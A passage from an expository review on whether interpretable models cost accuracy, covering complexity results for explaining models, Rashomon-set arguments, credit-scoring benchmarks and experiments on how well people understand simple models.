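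This works only if error is measured as the worst error on any input, because a copy that is wrong about one applicant in a billion has a negligible average error. The outputs must also be separate categories, such as "approve" and "refuse", so that any mistake is a completely wrong decision. If the model produced risk scores instead, a copy could be wrong by only 0.0001, which is too little to matter.

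Rao also assumes that greater capability requires greater complexity. But a short program can multiply thousand-digit numbers, and another could in principle play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation. A lending policy that gives a random answer for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no facts is useless, yet it is about as complex as a policy based on those facts can be. Rao's measure, Kolmogorov complexity, also ignores running time, so it rates the chess program as simple even though people could read the program in a minute and still have no idea why it preferred a particular move.

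It does follow, more narrowly, that a law requiring a short and perfectly accurate substitute for every possible model would be impossible to satisfy, because some models have no such substitute. This does not show that any actual law requires one.

### Finding a short explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, a computer may not find it in a reasonable time. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer four questions about models with yes/no inputs. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

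| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some facts are known, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

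For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long. A coNP-complete problem is similar, except that a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder still.

The smallest change to the facts that would alter a decision is easy to find in a linear model such as a points card. An engineer ranks the facts by how much each contributes to the decision and reverses them, largest first, until the decision changes. In a network, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so the engineer may have to test combinations of facts, and 30 yes/no facts have more than a billion combinations. Barceló and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption, that the smallest-change question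 is harder for a class of networks with 36 layers than for the same class with six.

Trees and linear models each have a hard question as well, so choosing an interpretable model does not make every explanation easy to compute. The smallest guaranteeing set is easier to find for one linear model than for one tree, but *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that it is harder to find for groups of linear models than for groups of trees. All these results concern the worst case as models grow. A computer can answer any of the four questions about a ten-question tree immediately, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that difficulty for a computer is the same as difficulty for a person.

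It is similarly hard to find a circuit inside a network, meaning a small group of neurons that can produce some behaviour on its own. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete if the circuit only has to reproduce the network's output for one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to do so for all inputs. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and even finding a circuit close to the minimum size is hard.

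An easier task is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit still works and contains at least one necessary neuron, though it may also contain many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods succeed at roughly this task, which would explain why they often find circuits that work on the tested inputs but fail on others.

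Worst-case hardness does not prevent success on particular networks. The single-input problem can be translated into a standard logic puzzle that existing software often handles well. Trained networks might also have some structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

Developers can give a model a structure that makes it easier to explain. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied when an auditor can prove that a model does not need one of its inputs, a problem that is coNP-complete in general. One test model classified handwritten digits from images divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values, which allows 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Because the model was a decision tree, Simas could compare the groups of inputs that reach each end point of the tree instead of checking every possible image.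 Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the model's decisions on 510 test images, but the model needed 15 across all possible inputs. An explanation based only on the test images would have left out four blocks that sometimes decide the answer.

### When requiring interpretability costs accuracy

All of these results apply to a model that is already fixed, but a bank that wants to predict repayment does not need to keep a particular network. Where a simpler model disagrees with the network, the simpler model may be right.

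Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, therefore ask what happens when developers may choose only from a set of interpretable models within a larger set. They divide a trained model's error into two parts:

total error = error of the best model in the set + extra error from learning with limited data

Restricting the set of models can never reduce the error of the best model in it, but it can reduce the extra error that comes from learning from limited data. This is because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data. Suppose the best possible network is wrong about 5% of applicants and the best points card about 7%. With 500 past loans, the extra error might be 6 percentage points for the network and 1 for the card, so the card would have the lower total error, 8% compared with 11%. With half a million loans,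 both extra errors might be close to zero, and the network would have the lower total, about 5% compared with 7%.

Requiring interpretability can thus lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. The usual formulas for the extra error depend on the worst model in the set being considered, and large networks often do better than this worst case, partly because of the preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) builds on this framework and places the trade-off in cases where no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. Models that are about equally accurate on the same data form what is called the Rashomon set, and researchers have to check for each task whether it contains an interpretable model.

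A readable model can exist but take too much computation to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "approve if the applicant is employed and has no debts, or owns a home and has a guarantor, or has savings and is a long-standing customer". Even if past decisions follow such a rule exactly, under standard assumptions no efficient method can always recover an accurate rule in that form.

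The task becomes manageable if the developers accept a longer form of the rule. The rule above is equivalent to eight conditions that must all hold. Each condition joins one item from every alternative with "or", such as "employed, or owns a home, or has savings". With ten yes/no facts, a computer can start from all 8,000 possible conditions and delete every one that some approved applicant fails. The remaining conditions will predict well if there are enough examples, but there may be hundreds of them, too many for anyone to take in. The bank would then have an opaque model of a simple policy because the readable version was too hard to compute.

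## Do simple models match black boxes on tabular data?

Researchers cannot tell from theory alone whether the accurate models for a given task include an interpretable one, so they have to build both interpretable and black-box models and compare them. Most of these comparisons use tabular data, such as a bank's loan records, in which each column already has a meaning, like age or income.

### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

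The statistician Leo Breiman argued against simple models in his 2001 article *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Breiman had invented the random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each case, and had helped develop CART, a method for building a single tree. In the article, he gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

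*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) revisits the article and the replies to it. One reply came from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley had found that scoring models using 27 to 36 facts about each borrower did equally well on test data. A scorecard, much like the bank's points card, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception.

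The idea of a trade-off spread anyway. In 2016, a call for proposals on explainable AI from DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, reproduces the chart and points out that it was not generated from data and that its axes have no units. Rudin also asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, a method from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

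Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When predicting failures in New York City's power grid, Rudin's team found that different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

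Hoadley's scorecard showed in 2001 that the trade-off isn't necessary. It is harder to say how often simple models match black boxes, and the answer depends on what counts as simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman was thinking only of linear models and CART trees. In a linear model, every extra year of age has to change the score by the same amount, but the risk that a released prisoner will reoffend falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model, or additive model for short, can follow this shape. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the values, so a person can still read it one curve at a time.

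CART has a different weakness. It builds a tree one split at a time by rules of thumb and never checks whether another tree of the same size would be better overall. Breiman saw that CART trees predicted only moderately well and attributed this to decision trees in general rather than to how CART builds them. Computers can now search for the best small tree, often in seconds or minutes, which was impossible when CART was published in 1984.

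### From many good models to a simple one

The main argument against the Occam dilemma also starts from Breiman's article. Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin's group argues that if many models fit the data well, some of them are probably simple.

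Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. They define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data. A model counts as good if its loss is at most θ higher than that of f*, the best model in the class. If the best model is wrong about 27% of past applicants and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that is wrong about at most 28% of them. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

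Suppose that a class contains 100,000 models and that 1% of them are good, meaning that they do nearly as well as the best one. Before looking at any data, someone picks 526 of the models at random and labels them "simple". The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%, so at least one simple model is almost certainly good. If only 0.1% of the models were good, it would take 5,156 simple models to be equally sure.

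Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that this example is artificial, because simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones. If the risk of default is lowest in middle age, every model that is linear in age will miss the pattern, however many complex models capture it. Counting models can also be misleading. Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change a network's outputs. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion such arrangements, so a Rashomon set could contain trillions of networks that all compute the same complicated function.

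A more realistic version of the argument assumes that simple models lie close to complex ones. It has three steps:

1. For every good complex model, there is a simple model whose predictions differ from it by at most a small distance δ.
2. The loss changes gradually, so a small change in the predictions makes only a small difference to the loss.
3. If the Rashomon set includes everything within δ of some complex model, it also includes that model's simple neighbour.

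For example, a complex model might estimate a separate risk for every year of age, while a simple one uses five-year bands and never differs from it by more than 0.02. Suppose the loss is the average gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Switching to the simple model then adds at most 0.02 to the loss. If the complex model was 0.01 worse than the best model and θ is 0.03, the simple model is in the Rashomon set too. A larger set can hold more non-overlapping neighbourhoods, each containing at least one simple model. The theorem therefore gives a minimum number of good simple models, which grows with the size of the set.

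The argument depends mostly on its first step, the assumption that every complex model has a close simple neighbour. If that is true, it is not surprising that some simple model is accurate. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend the assumption by pointing out that small trees can approximate larger ones, and that any set of boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) is equivalent to one deeper tree. But that deeper tree may be far too large to read. The theorem shows when an accurate simple model must exist, but Semenova and colleagues write that most of their conditions are not simple to verify for the methods and datasets that people use. A bank, for example, can't easily check that its own data meet them.

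The bank can still look for indirect evidence. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first. If very different methods are about equally accurate without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model is worth looking for. For some kinds of simple model, researchers can now list the whole set. The program TreeFARMS finds every sparse decision tree whose score, which combines accuracy with a penalty for size, is close to the best. It found 1,365 such trees for one criminal-justice dataset, and users can browse them for one that fits what they know about the subject.

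### How noise helps simple models

A prediction problem is noisy if the same inputs can have different outcomes. For example, two borrowers may have identical records, but one repays and the other loses a job and defaults. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such noise is one reason real tabular datasets so often have large Rashomon sets.

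Some of the effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose one model is wrong about 5% of cases and another about 10%, and then a random 20% of the outcomes are reversed. The first model is now wrong whenever it was right and the outcome changed, or it was wrong and the outcome did not change:

- First model: (0.95 × 0.2) + (0.05 × 0.8) = 23%
- Second model: (0.90 × 0.2) + (0.10 × 0.8) = 26%

The gap has shrunk from five points to three, which brings the second model into the Rashomon set if θ is three points. In general, reversing a share ρ of the outcomes multiplies every such gap by 1 − 2ρ.

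Semenova and colleagues describe how noise also leads a careful analyst to simpler models. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case, so its score on the training data becomes a less reliable guide to its performance on new data. The analyst notices that complex models do worse on data kept out of training and switches to a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in that class perform nearly as well as the best one, so an even simpler model may be among them.

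The researchers tested parts of this path on real datasets. They added noise to four datasets and found that the CART tree depth that performed best on held-out data fell as the noise increased. On 12 datasets, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes, with 25 random draws at each noise level, and the number of good trees of depth four rose on average. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the class of models became more complex. The researchers admit that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these and not on tight mathematical bounds.

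The analyst has less reason to simplify as the amount of data grows, as in the earlier comparison of 500 past loans with half a million. The gaps shrink regardless of how much data there is.

What the measured gap means depends on where the noise comes from. If 20% of the outcomes in the example are truly unpredictable, the bank loses only three points of accuracy by using the second model. If the reversals are clerical errors, the gap in predicting what really happened is still five points, and the faulty records make it look smaller. Semenova and colleagues cite reports that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy, and they suspect that clerical mistakes account for some of this. A tie on badly kept records is therefore weaker evidence for the simple model than a tie on accurate ones.

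Rudin's 2025 article limits the argument to noisy problems. Labeling a photograph that contains a chair is not noisy, because the correct label is always "chair". Rudin writes that enormously complex neural networks now dominate problems of this sort, including computer vision and language, but "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems.

This limit also explains why it is harder to explain a network with a simple model than to replace it with one. A network always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no noise, and Rudin and colleagues accept that simpler models will generally be less accurate at imitating them. Repayment is noisy, so a points card could predict it as well as the network does and still be a poor copy of the network.

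However, noise can't be the only difference between the two kinds of problem. Rudin and colleagues themselves mention a standard collection of handwritten digits that has little noise, yet almost any method does well on it because the digits are easy to tell apart. Language poses the opposite problem for the theory. Language models learn to predict the next word, and the same opening words can continue in many ways, so the task is very noisy by the definition above. Yet no known simple model comes close to large networks on language, so the first step of the argument fails, and noise can't make up for that. Tables are different partly because people have turned the world into a few meaningful columns before any training starts.

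### The credit-scoring challenge

Comparisons of risk models often report AUC as well as accuracy. AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk and, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on where the bank draws the line between approval and refusal. It is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two defaulters scored 0.8 and 0.4, and three people who repaid scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model correctly ranks five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", because it equals the area under a graph of correct alarms against false alarms.

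In 2018 FICO released a dataset for a competition in which entrants had to explain black-box models. The dataset has 23 columns of credit history and records whether each borrower defaulted. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers did not think a model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. The table gives the results of seven methods over ten test portions of the data, with the spread after each figure.

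| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% ± 2.3 | 0.799 ± 0.022 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 ± 0.028 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 ± 0.026 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% ± 2.9 | 0.795 ± 0.027 |
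| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 ± 0.017 |

The two-layer additive model sorts the columns into groups, such as those about late payments, calculates a score for each group and combines the scores. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum and converts it into a probability. A support vector machine separates the two classes of borrowers with a straight or curved boundary.

The additive model beats the best black box by only 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.007 of AUC, which is smaller than the spread, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Even simpler models came close. A decision tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, was right about 72% of the time. An additive model that used only 11 of the columns reached 72.3% accuracy and an AUC of 0.790. These two models work very differently, because the tree relies entirely on combinations of conditions and the additive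 model uses none.

This result is a strong counterexample to the claim that accuracy always requires complexity, especially since the organisers expected the opposite. It is weaker evidence about tabular data in general. Rudin helped to design the two-layer model, so the comparison isn't independent. The borrowers also seem to be an unusually difficult group with a high risk of default, and every method was wrong about more than a quarter of them. If noise favours simple models, they should do well on a dataset like this.

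### Newer comparisons

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) found a small gap in favour of black boxes. The study used 13 real tabular datasets. Eight of them involve sorting cases into two classes, on subjects such as heart disease, spam email, speech sounds and wine quality. Selbæk and Hammer trained four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines), tuned each one and repeated everything on 20 random splits of the data. They also fitted a linear model and an additive model to the same outcomes.

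Their main purpose was to test post-hoc explanations. If an explanation correctly describes how each input affects a black box, they reasoned, it should be possible to add up the effects and recover the predictions. They tried this with four popular methods:

- SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs.
- Partial dependence plots show the average prediction when one input is set to each possible value.
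- Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the prediction as one input moves through narrow intervals.
- LIME fits a simple model around each individual case.

| Predictor | Average AUC on eight tables |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP effects | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence effects | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Sum of accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
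| Sum of LIME effects | 0.845 |

The additive model closes half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another, as the effect of income depended on debt in the toy loan network. A purely additive model can't represent interactions. Some interpretable models can, because they add a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs, but the study did not include one, so an interpretable model might score above 0.900. Black boxes might also score above 0.917, because that figure is an average over four kinds and a bank would use whichever was best on its own data. The average over eight tables could also hide a large gap on one table and none on the others.

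SHAP and partial dependence lost little accuracy in predicting outcomes, while the other two explanation methods did worse than the plain linear model. But an explanation can predict outcomes well without fully describing the black box. Across all 13 tables, the sums of SHAP effects accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. Selbæk and Hammer also prove that if the inputs are statistically independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of a model. That summary leaves out only the interactions between inputs, which an additive model would also leave out. A bank that keeps its black box and publishes one curve per input therefore keeps the extra accuracy, but the curves don't show where that accuracy comes from.

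The choice of interpretable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, a public collection. Nine of the methods predict quantities, such as a price, and seven sort cases into two classes. The study included no black box, so it can't measure the trade-off, but it shows which interpretable models a fair test should include.

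The methods ranked in a clear order at predicting quantities, with explainable boosting machines first. These are additive models that build each curve from many small trees and can include some pairs of inputs. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and linear models were near the bottom. A researcher who compared black boxes only with linear models would therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models, as Rudin thinks Breiman did. Explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage at sorting cases into classes, but most methods overlapped too much to rank. This fits the FICO results, where plain logistic regression did about as well as everything else.

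The study does not fully support Rudin's account of decision trees. Rudin sees "a world of difference" between CART trees and optimised trees. Billa and colleagues found that ordinary trees, which like CART trees grow one split at a time, predicted about as well as optimised ones and perhaps slightly better. The optimised trees were much smaller, so their advantage was that they were easier to read. They also took roughly 100 times as long to train, although the researchers limited the final training of any model to five minutes. That would be no problem for a bank, but it might be impractical for someone who retrains thousands of models a day.

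Among the interpretable models, adding squares and products of the inputs to a linear model made its predictions more accurate but left many more terms to read. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which concentrated on additive models, as strong evidence against the usual view that black boxes are more accurate than interpretable models.

None of the comparisons described here includes a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables and then applied to a new one. Such a network could score higher than boosted trees or a small neural network, so an interpretable model that matches those might not match it.

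### When a gap of one or two points matters

A one-point drop in accuracy can be trivial or serious, depending on how accurate the model already was. A drop from 73.8% to 72.8% raises the number of errors by about 4%, while a drop from 99% to 98% doubles it. The gap that Selbæk and Hammer found lies between these cases. The additive model put 100 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, about a fifth more than the black boxes' 83.

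A small gap in accuracy may also be due to chance in which examples ended up in the test data. Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 loans and they disagree on 100 of them. If one model is right on 55 of these and the other on 45, their accuracies differ by one percentage point. But 100 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. If the bank tests 100,000 loans and gets the same proportions, the split is 5,500 to 4,500, which chance would almost never produce.

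Even a real gap matters only if it affects decisions. One point of accuracy means 10,000 more wrong decisions a year for a lender with a million applications, but only five for a lender with 500. AUC is less directly tied to decisions because it gives equal weight to every pair of a positive and a negative case, wherever they fall in the ranking. A hospital that can offer extra care to only 1% of its patients needs the right patients at the top of the list. A model with a lower AUC could be better at that if its mistakes are mostly among patients the hospital would not have selected anyway. The hospital should therefore compare how well the models choose that 1%.

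Any accuracy lost by choosing a simple model also has to be weighed against the errors people can find by reading it. In Rudin's power-grid project, correcting the data helped more than choosing the best algorithm. This benefit depends on somebody examining the model and being able to improve the data, so benchmarks don't measure it, because they give every method the same fixed table.

Two models can also have the same accuracy and treat individuals differently. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column of the data at a time to measure how much several of the FICO models relied on it. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk raised the loss by 18% for the boosted trees but only 1% for the two-layer additive model. Scrambling the number of recent credit inquiries raised it by 1% for the boosted trees and 8% for the additive model. A bank that switches from the boosted trees to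 the additive model may therefore make about as many mistakes as before, but about different people. An applicant who reads the additive model can find out why this bank refused the loan, but not which facts cause borrowers to default, since an equally accurate model may rely on different ones.

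## Do people understand the models that are called interpretable?

When researchers compare the accuracy of models, they usually classify a model as interpretable by its type. They assume that people can understand a small decision tree or a weighted sum, and at most they count its parts. But a bank that gives up a percentage point of accuracy to use an interpretable model needs to know how much better people will understand it, and only experiments with people can show that.

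### Ways to measure interpretability

The easiest way to measure interpretability is to count a model's rules, inputs or tree levels. Billa and colleagues, for example, limited the depth of their ordinary trees so that a person could inspect the whole model and calculate its output. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, point out that such counts aren't comparable across different kinds of model. A tree with eight end points and a weighted sum of eight inputs both score eight, but they may not be equally easy to understand.

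Another measure, simulatability, is how well people can predict a model's output, including its mistakes. In a test of an image model that identifies birds, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts a response as successful if the participant chose the same class as the model. An expert who names every bird correctly would therefore fail whenever the model is wrong.

Researchers can also test whether people notice a model's errors, or ask them how well they understand it. These measures can disagree, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They invented an AI that sorted line graphs into two classes, so they knew which stretch of each line decided the answer. They then highlighted a stretch that overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the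 AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

People predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, so predicting well doesn't prove that someone knows the AI's rule. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only in the group with fully correct highlighting.

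### How a clear model can hide its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. The simpler version used two inputs:

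price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A longer version kept these weights and added six inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. One group saw the two-input model with its weights, and another saw it as a black box. Two more groups saw the eight-input model in the same two ways, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and both models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments. Any difference between the four groups with a model therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

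After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and estimated the sale price. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, as the researchers expected. People who saw the eight-input formula guessed least accurately, although they had more information than those who saw no formula. Both formulas are weighted sums, which researchers usually call interpretable.

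Understanding the simple model did not make people follow it more closely. Their price estimates were about as far from its predictions as other people's estimates were from those of the eight-input black box. They would have done better to accept the simple model's predictions, which were more accurate on average than their own estimates. The third experiment measured how closely people followed the models using weight of advice, the share of the distance from their first guess to the model's prediction that they move after seeing it. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance and scores 0.5. Scores for the simple clear model and the eight-input black box did not differ significantly.

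The researchers also tested whether people would correct a serious mistake. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

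| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did visible weights reduce correction of the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Two-input model only, and no guessing of its predictions | Yes |
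| 4, with a warning | 403 | As above, plus a message that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd layout. Second, people who had just worked out the model's high prediction may have stayed close to it, while those with a black box wrongly expected the model to allow for the layout and so started from a lower figure. The second explanation can't fully explain the effect, because it returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's predictions. The warning fits the first explanation, since it drew attention back to the apartment.

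The visible weights did help the researchers, who could see that the model overvalued bathrooms and used this to design the test apartments. They write that finding such a weakness in a black box would have been harder. The experiments therefore don't contradict Rudin's experience that reading a model can reveal its faults. Someone checking the model can study the formula as a whole, whereas the participants had to use it to value one apartment after another.

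### Tests with teachers and property workers

The apartment experiments used members of the public and only linear models. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, instead recruited people who worked in relevant fields and showed them several kinds of model. They ran two surveys with 168 participants each. One surveyed people in school education, using models that predicted which students would fail their final year. The other surveyed people in property rental and leasing, using models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

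Each participant used one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear model, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, with or without a SHAP breakdown of each prediction. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house, named its most important input overall, and rated their understanding and confusion.

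People did not answer the two factual questions significantly better with either kind of model. In both surveys, they found the interpretable models more confusing than the black boxes, and the property workers also felt they understood them less well. Bell and colleagues' statistics show this advantage for black boxes, although they summarise the results as no difference on any of their four measures.

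The type of question mattered too. People with the linear formula were among the best at naming the most important input but did relatively poorly at predicting a single output. A formula shows which weights are large, but predicting an output from it takes arithmetic. When asked for the most important input, many people with a tree chose the one at the top of the diagram, or one at the bottom, even though the instructions told them which inputs mattered most. In the housing survey, 71 of the 84 people with the linear model named the house's grade. Of the 76 people with the tree, 30 named the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the grade.

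These results are weaker evidence for black boxes than they may seem. Every participant saw a ranking of the model's inputs by importance, so even the random forest without SHAP came with an explanation. Each person answered only one question of each type per model, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that black-box and interpretable models are equally easy to understand. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people misread the second question as being about the particular student or house.

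The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the best black-box and interpretable models were within one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. In the housing task, however, when only the quarter of houses with the highest scores counted, about 85% of the best black box's picks were correct, compared with about 78% for the best interpretable model. No participant saw that black box, a set of boosted trees, so the study can't show how understandable the more accurate model was.

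Bell and colleagues compare black boxes to televisions, which people can use without knowing how they work. The comparison is reasonable for a teacher who only needs to anticipate ordinary predictions, but it is less reassuring for unusual cases. In the apartment experiments, people using black-box models expected the model to account for three bathrooms being too many for one bedroom, and it didn't.

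### Whether people understand the inputs

A short rule can still be hard to understand if the reader doesn't know what its inputs mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" are too low. Most people know what income is, but they can't tell what the bank means by "character". The researchers developed two questionnaires to measure how well people think they understand an input and its connection to the outcome, and tested them on 1,440 participants.

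*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes a pilot with 54 usable responses. People rated "Partner" the least understandable input in a phone company's data and "hearing (left)" the least understandable in a medical dataset. The words are familiar, so the researchers suspect that people didn't know how the values were recorded.

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), the same group then tested whether more familiar inputs lead to better explanations. They trained random forests on either the five most informative inputs or the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. In the model that predicts whether a patient smokes, choosing the more understandable inputs replaced two laboratory measurements, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, changed by less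 than 0.2 percentage points on either dataset.

Sixty people compared pairs of explanations and said which they understood better. They chose the one with more understandable inputs in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The explanations with more understandable inputs scored only 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 higher for the medical data, and neither difference was statistically significant. Consistent differences between participants accounted for 55% and 80% of the remaining variation in the ratings, so the ratings depended much more on the participant than on the explanation.

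Both tests measured how well people thought they understood, and Baer and colleagues' results give reason for caution about such self-assessments. Inputs that people don't understand are as much a problem for interpretable models as for black boxes. A points card that gives two points for high GTP is easy to add up, but many patients would not know what GTP is.

### Interpretable to whom?

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now ask a language model to predict another model's output using an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanation. A language model that can do the original task may predict the right output without it.

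Singh and colleagues reduced this risk by using made-up data, so that the answers had to come from the printed description of the model. They wanted models that AI agents could interpret, and scored each one by the share of 157 questions that GPT-4o, a language model, answered correctly from the description. Ordinary linear regression scored 69%, a small tree 66% and TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, 17%. TabPFN was also the most accurate of the 16 standard methods, so there was a clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to GPT-4o. Coding agents then wrote hundreds of new models, one of which scored 71% and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. These scores don't show whether a person could follow the new models.

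The studies with people also have limits. Bell and colleagues' participants spent about ten minutes on the survey and had nothing at stake. An expert auditor might spend weeks on one model, with software to help, and could learn from a formula that confuses a beginner. The experiments also don't show how well people could understand a large language model, because they used models that only estimated a price or chose a class. A large language model is too big for anyone to understand as a whole, so researchers would have to test understanding of some smaller part of it.

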